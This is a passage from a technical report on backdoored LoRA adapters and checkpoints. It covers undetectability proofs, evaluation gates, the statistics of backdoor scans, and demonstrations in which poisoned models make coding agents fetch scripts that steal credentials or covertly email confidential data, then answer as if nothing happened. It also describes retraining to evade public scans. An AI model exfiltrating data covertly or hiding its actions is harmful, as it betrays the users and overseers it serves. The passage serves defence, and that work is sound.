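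Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general logic circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can protect every possible network. They think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the scrambled circuits used in their proof.

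### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Its example is a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at a maximum like a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the correct answer has a majority about 99% of the time.

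The paper proves that similar methods can clean a suspect model when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a nearly linear or polynomial relationship. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check, but the attacker may otherwise alter it in any way. For a nearly linear task, cleaning one prediction requires no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of input features.

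The original model must be much more accurate than the cleaned predictions need to be. In the basic linear method, a model with 100 input features must be accurate to within 1/2000 of a unit on most inputs to guarantee a cleaned prediction within one unit. When the correct answers have no pattern, cleaning a model through queries is no easier than learning the task from scratch. The paper does not cover language tasks such as spotting prompt injections, and finding more realistic tasks that allow this kind of cleaning remains an open problem.

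In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed the simpler remedy of adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a bigger change.

### How far the theorems apply to adapters

None of these papers proves that an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor in a low-rank update to a known base model, or that a defender can efficiently detect every such backdoor. The defender seems to have an advantage with adapters, because the attacker cannot change the base model and has far fewer parameters to adjust, and the defender can examine the update separately.

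The undetectability proofs do not carry over easily to LoRA adapters. The signature backdoor adds a checking circuit alongside the original network, while a standard adapter can only adjust existing matrices. Such a circuit might be built from low-rank adjustments, but these papers do not show how.

The matrix A in an adapter resembles the first layer that Bogdanov and colleagues require, since it usually starts out random and compresses its input. But ordinary LoRA training changes A, and A's inputs are not whole numbers. The base model's term, W₀x, also bypasses A, so two inputs that A maps to the same vector can still produce different outputs.

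Comparing an adapter with its base model does not guarantee that a defender can detect a backdoor either. Undetectability is defined by comparing backdoored files with honest ones, and honest adapters also change the base model. The defender would have to know what honest adapters for that task look like, and weight-only scans already struggle with this.

Christiano and colleagues' theorem for unlimited computing power covers adapters that give one of two answers, such as Lelle's security filter. The value of d cannot exceed the number of bits in the adapter, which is 48 million for a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B (three million numbers at 16 bits each). With the constants in their proof sketch, the defender would be right at least 99% of the time if the backdoor changed fewer than about 1 in 72 billion answers. For a full checkpoint of the same model, the threshold is about 1 in 190 trillion.

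By this measure, a backdoor is much harder to hide in a small adapter. But the defence behind these figures would take far too long to run, and the maker of a real adapter chooses the trigger, which the basic rules of the game forbid.

### Why scans can still work

Some scans detect more than 90% of the backdoors in their tests. This is compatible with the undetectability theorems, which state that at least one way of planting a backdoor defeats every efficient scan, because the tests cover only a few ways of planting one. Most of the tested backdoors came from ordinary training on poisoned examples, with no attempt to make the weights look like those of clean models. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoned data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical methods could already find its traces.

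Most of the proofs describe what happens as the security parameter grows, so they do not show how large a real model must be for a backdoor to stay hidden. If their assumptions hold, no efficient scan can be reliable for every neural network. A high detection rate on known attacks therefore does not prove that a file is clean.

In practice, an attacker may not need anything so sophisticated: Khilar evaded his own scan without any cryptography.

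## Evaluation gates before deployment

No scan can prove that every kind of backdoor is absent, so an organisation that uses other people's adapters needs a procedure for deciding which ones to trust, and with what. An evaluation gate is a set of checks that an adapter or checkpoint must pass before deployment. It makes sense to run the quick checks first, so that fewer files need the slow ones.

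| Stage | What it can catch | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the source and the file's hash | Impostors, altered copies, a substituted base model | A backdoor that the real publisher added or inherited |
| Load the file safely | Code in pickle files, hidden data, altered chat templates | Anything the model learned |
| Scan the weights | Backdoors like those used to build the scan | Backdoors in matrices the scan skips, or ones made to evade it |
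| Run targeted and trigger-recovery scans | Guessable triggers, fixed target texts, memorised trigger phrases | Unexpected triggers whose effect varies with the request |
| Test with the real tools and hardware | Harmful actions in situations the testers recreate | Situations nobody thinks to recreate |

After these stages, someone decides whether to approve the file, reject it or allow it only for limited uses.

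Loading needs strict rules because criminals have already published files that attack when they are loaded. The pickle files that Ali reported collected the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. A gate can prevent this by accepting only formats that hold no code. It can also compare a file's length with the space its listed weights should occupy. This check would expose both of the trojans that ThreatRoundup describes as sitting after the last block of weights, including the compressed one.

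*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) argues for scanning weights before running anything, because someone screening a whole repository may have to assess many adapters before being allowed to run any. The argument is weaker for a company with one adapter to check. Once the file has loaded safely, the adapter can only produce output, and running it on an isolated machine takes few resources.

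*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommends comparing a full checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) notes that advanced AI agents can also identify unusual edits to the weights. However, an agent's approval should not replace the comparison, because one of the two agents tested by Zeng and colleagues labelled 47 backdoored checkpoints clean.

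Official guidance is more general. AISLE notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, covers backdoored models under both supply-chain risks and data and model poisoning, and that the US standards agency NIST includes them in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Supply Chain*, a summary of the supply-chain risks, mentions tampered adapters merged into a trusted base model. Such lists help ensure that a gate covers adapters, but they do not specify what recall a company should demand from a scan.

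CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) announces a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. Because this is a security vendor's claim about its own work, a customer would want to know the method's recall and false positive rate on adapters that CrowdStrike did not make.

### Two demonstrations with agents

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026 by a company that sells security testing, describes the kind of attack a gate has to stop. The researchers trained a backdoored adapter for Qwen 2.5 7B on 500 clean and 125 poisoned examples, merged it into the base model and connected the result to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a request ended with a certain greeting, the agent downloaded and ran a script that sent the project's stored credentials to the researchers. The model made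 the download call on all 50 triggered test prompts and the correct tool call on all 50 ordinary ones.

The 7B version cost about $8 to train, and the whole project cost less than $50. On a 1.5B model with a simpler task, 15 poisoned examples among 1,500 produced a backdoor that worked 75% to 98% of the time across three training runs, with accuracy on clean inputs of at least 99%.

ProjectDiscovery claims that almost none of the checks companies run today would detect such a model. This is plausible for malware scanners and ordinary benchmarks. It may underestimate backdoor scans, because the model produced nearly the same command every time, and BAIT was designed to find fixed targets of this kind.

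The model contained only the script's address. Whoever controls that address can replace the script after the model passes the gate, so a tester who catches a model fetching an unexpected script should reject the model even if the script is harmless.

Red Hat, which sells software for running AI systems, reproduced a different attack in *LoRA backdoor threat* (September 2026). The research group originsec created the original. The adapter turns a small Qwen model into a laboratory assistant that can send email. When a prompt contains confidential drug data, the assistant emails the data to an outside address and then answers as if nothing had happened. Training on 270 examples, 130 of them poisoned, took about six minutes on a consumer graphics card.

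The trigger is a topic that the assistant's users would bring up during their normal work. In the published demonstration, two prompts with confidential data set off a simulated email to the attacker, and two ordinary prompts did not. Four prompts are enough to show that the attack can work, but too few to estimate reliably how often it does.

According to the article, Red Hat's products "shut it down". Most of the controls it describes stop people from loading unapproved adapters into a running server. Such loading is a real danger because, with one setting turned on in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, anyone who can reach the server can add an adapter, use it and remove it, leaving only an ordinary log entry. The setting is off by default, and Red Hat is right to recommend blocking it, since an evaluation gate is of little use if people can load adapters without passing it.

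But in the article's example, the company's staff chose and deployed the adapter themselves, so controls on who may load an adapter would not have helped. The network rule printed in the article restricts only incoming connections to the model server, so it would not have stopped the outgoing email. The article addresses this case in one brief recommendation, to test adapters on adversarial prompts before they go into production.

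### Testing with the real tools and hardware

Red Hat suggests testing with prompts that should not lead to any tool call, prompts with confidential-looking content, and canaries, which are fake secrets that reveal a leak if they turn up anywhere else. The tester has to record every tool call, because the visible answer may look normal. In Red Hat's demonstration, the model's hidden reasoning explicitly described the theft, but the adapters made by Chang and colleagues showed that testers can't count on that.

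Test sessions also need to run for many turns and include occasional errors. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes a session in which a model with ten edited neurons was supposed to repair a web server. The first three turns looked normal, but after a connection error, the model responded with a command that fetched and ran the attacker's script. A test of single questions would have missed the backdoor.

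Pogorelec reports an example in which a change of date triggered the backdoor. Testers can set the clock forward to check for this, vary the length of the input, or insert the names of real customers. They should test the finished build, after any merging and compression, on the type of machine that will run it, because CertiK found that the same weights behaved differently on different hardware.

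### Why more ordinary prompts hardly help

Running more test prompts may not make up for a lack of ideas about what the trigger might be. If a share q of ordinary prompts contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of n test prompts contains it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of ordinary prompts with the trigger | 100 test prompts | 1,000 test prompts | 100,000 test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99.4% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
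| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a tester needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including it. A phrase like "Quartz ledger:" is probably much rarer than that in ordinary text, and an attacker can always choose a rarer one.

More prompts help when the trigger is common in the intended use. A laboratory that tried Red Hat's adapter on a few dozen of its own past requests, with the names and numbers changed, would probably trigger the backdoor several times, while a general benchmark with no drug data might never do so. A few hundred prompts from the adapter's actual work are therefore probably more useful than a much larger public test set.

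### False alarms among 10,000 adapters

Suppose a hub or a large company scans 10,000 adapters, of which 10 have a backdoor. Nobody knows the true proportion, so this figure is only an example. If the scan has 85% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it flags:

- 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 backdoored adapters, so usually 8 or 9
- 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 clean adapters, so about 100

About 8% of the flagged adapters have a backdoor. If an analyst needs two hours for each of the roughly 108 flagged adapters, the review takes more than five working weeks. The scan misses 1.5 backdoored adapters on average. An adapter that passes has about a 0.015% chance of having a backdoor, compared with 0.1% before the scan.

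Accuracy, the share of all files that a scan labels correctly, is misleading here because a scan that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes a scan built on the same kinds of statistics as the 20-number scan and reports 97% accuracy with fewer than 2% false positives in a test on 500 adapters. That is a good laboratory result, but a 2% false positive rate would mean about 200 false alarms among the 10,000 adapters.

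### What a small clean sample allows

Published false positive rates often come from a few dozen clean files or fewer. If a scan flags none of n clean files, the highest true rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a scan raises no false alarms on n clean files, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is the rate at which it would have only a one-in-20 chance of that result. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n.

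| Clean files tested, none flagged | Highest compatible false positive rate | False alarms at that rate among 9,990 clean adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | About 2,060 |
| 50 | 5.8% | About 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |

The Microsoft scanner's similarity score had no false positives on 13 clean models, and the 20-number scan had none on 50 clean test adapters for each base model. The true false positive rates may well be much lower than the upper limits these sample sizes allow, but the samples are too small to show it. ProjectDiscovery ran 50 ordinary prompts without a misfire, which by the same formula is still compatible with a false trigger rate of nearly 6%. Users would eventually notice a rate that high.

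The limit is valid only if the clean files resemble those that will be scanned later. A company that trains its own adapters has a good source of such files, because it knows where they came from. It will learn more about its own false alarms by scanning 300 of them for the base model it uses than from any published table.

### When a second scan helps

Suppose the organisation adds a second scan, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and the two scans' errors are independent. The organisation can flag an adapter when both scans flag it, or when at least one does.

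| Rule | Backdoored adapters flagged (of 10) | Clean adapters flagged (of 9,990) | Share of flagged adapters with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan only | 8.5 | 100 | 8% |
| Both scans must flag it | 6.8 | 5 | 58% |
| Either scan may flag it | 9.7 | 594 | 1.6% |

Requiring both scans to flag an adapter removes nearly all the false alarms but misses another 1.7 backdoored adapters on average. The second scan adds little computation because it runs only on adapters the first one flagged. BAIT took about 13 minutes per model in its main test. At that speed, one machine could check 108 adapters in a day and would need three months to check 10,000.

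Treating a file as suspect if either scan flags it catches almost every backdoor, but leaves about 600 files to review. This may be too many for a hub, though not for a company that wants one adapter and can easily choose another if the first is flagged.

How much a second scan improves recall depends on whether the two scans miss the same backdoors. The first scan misses 15% of backdoors and the second misses 20%, so if their misses are independent, together they would miss 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%. If the second scan misses every backdoor that the first one misses, the two together still miss 15%, and adding the second scan only produces almost 500 more false alarms.

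Scans are most likely to complement each other when they rely on different evidence. In Lelle's tests, the weight statistic detected weak backdoors that the probe battery could miss, and the battery still worked on a larger model where the weight statistic was unreliable. Bulut's behavioural check likewise exposed most of the adapters that had passed a check of their weights.

Two scans that look quite different can still share a blind spot. Two weight scans that read only the attention matrices will both miss a backdoor in the MLP matrices, even if they compute different statistics. BAIT and the Microsoft scanner search for different things, but neither would have a fixed text to find if a backdoor were triggered by the length of the input and gave a different harmful answer each time. Chen and colleagues report that their blended adapters resisted a range of existing defences better than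 earlier attacks did.

An attacker can also create a shared blind spot by running public scans before uploading. If 3% of backdoors get past both scans above by chance, an attacker who keeps retraining would need about 33 attempts on average, which would cost about $270 at ProjectDiscovery's $8 per training run. If the misses depend on something the attacker can choose, such as the trigger, one attempt may be enough. It therefore helps to keep at least one check private, such as the in-house prompts and fake secrets used in the tests with real tools.

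### Approving, rejecting or restricting

An adapter flagged by the first scan has only an 8% chance of having a backdoor, but that can still justify rejecting it. If a backdoor would cost the company $1 million, the expected loss from using a flagged adapter is about $78,000, compared with about $150 for one that passed. A team that can train a replacement for less than the difference should do so, even though the flagged adapter is probably clean. A hub that rejected every flagged adapter would be accusing about a hundred honest publishers, so it could instead add a warning or ask for a closer review.

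Repairing the file is less attractive. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb's commentary on ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, reports that setting the adapter's late MLP layers to zero reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to only 77%, although the backdoor was supposed to be concentrated there. A user who didn't know the trigger could not have measured this reduction.

When the evidence is mixed, restricting the adapter is a reasonable choice. The organisation might allow it to summarise public documents but give it no tools, or use it only with a run-time monitor. Any decision applies only to the version that was evaluated.

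### Limiting permissions after a pass

Small risks add up across many deployments. If a company uses 200 adapters that each have a 0.015% chance of hiding a backdoor after passing the scan, the chance that at least one is backdoored is about 3%. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind the neuron-editing attack, wrote more generally that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", as Pogorelec reports.

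The actions a backdoor can trigger depend on the agent's permissions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each let an attacker run code on the victim's computer. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated sandbox, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring a person's approval for high-impact tool calls. An earlier Microsoft post, from February 2026, recommends combining tests before deployment with monitoring afterwards.

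In Red Hat's laboratory, allowing the assistant to email only internal addresses would have blocked the theft while still letting it write to colleagues. In ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, the script could steal the credentials because they were in the project folder, so an agent in a sandbox without them would have had much less to send. Restricting downloads to well-known sites would not have been enough, because the researchers kept the script on GitHub, which many programmers need.

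Human approval works only if the person can recognise a harmful action. In the command-line attack by Dong and colleagues, the trigger was a request to install a code editor, so the user was expecting a download command and might well have approved the malicious one.

Limiting a model's permissions also does little when the harm comes from its answers. Lelle's filter has no tools, but it can still do harm by labelling an attack as benign. A medical adapter can do harm by recommending the wrong drug. For such uses, the organisation needs a separate check on the answers, ideally by a model from a different publisher with a different base model, so that one trigger is unlikely to affect both models.
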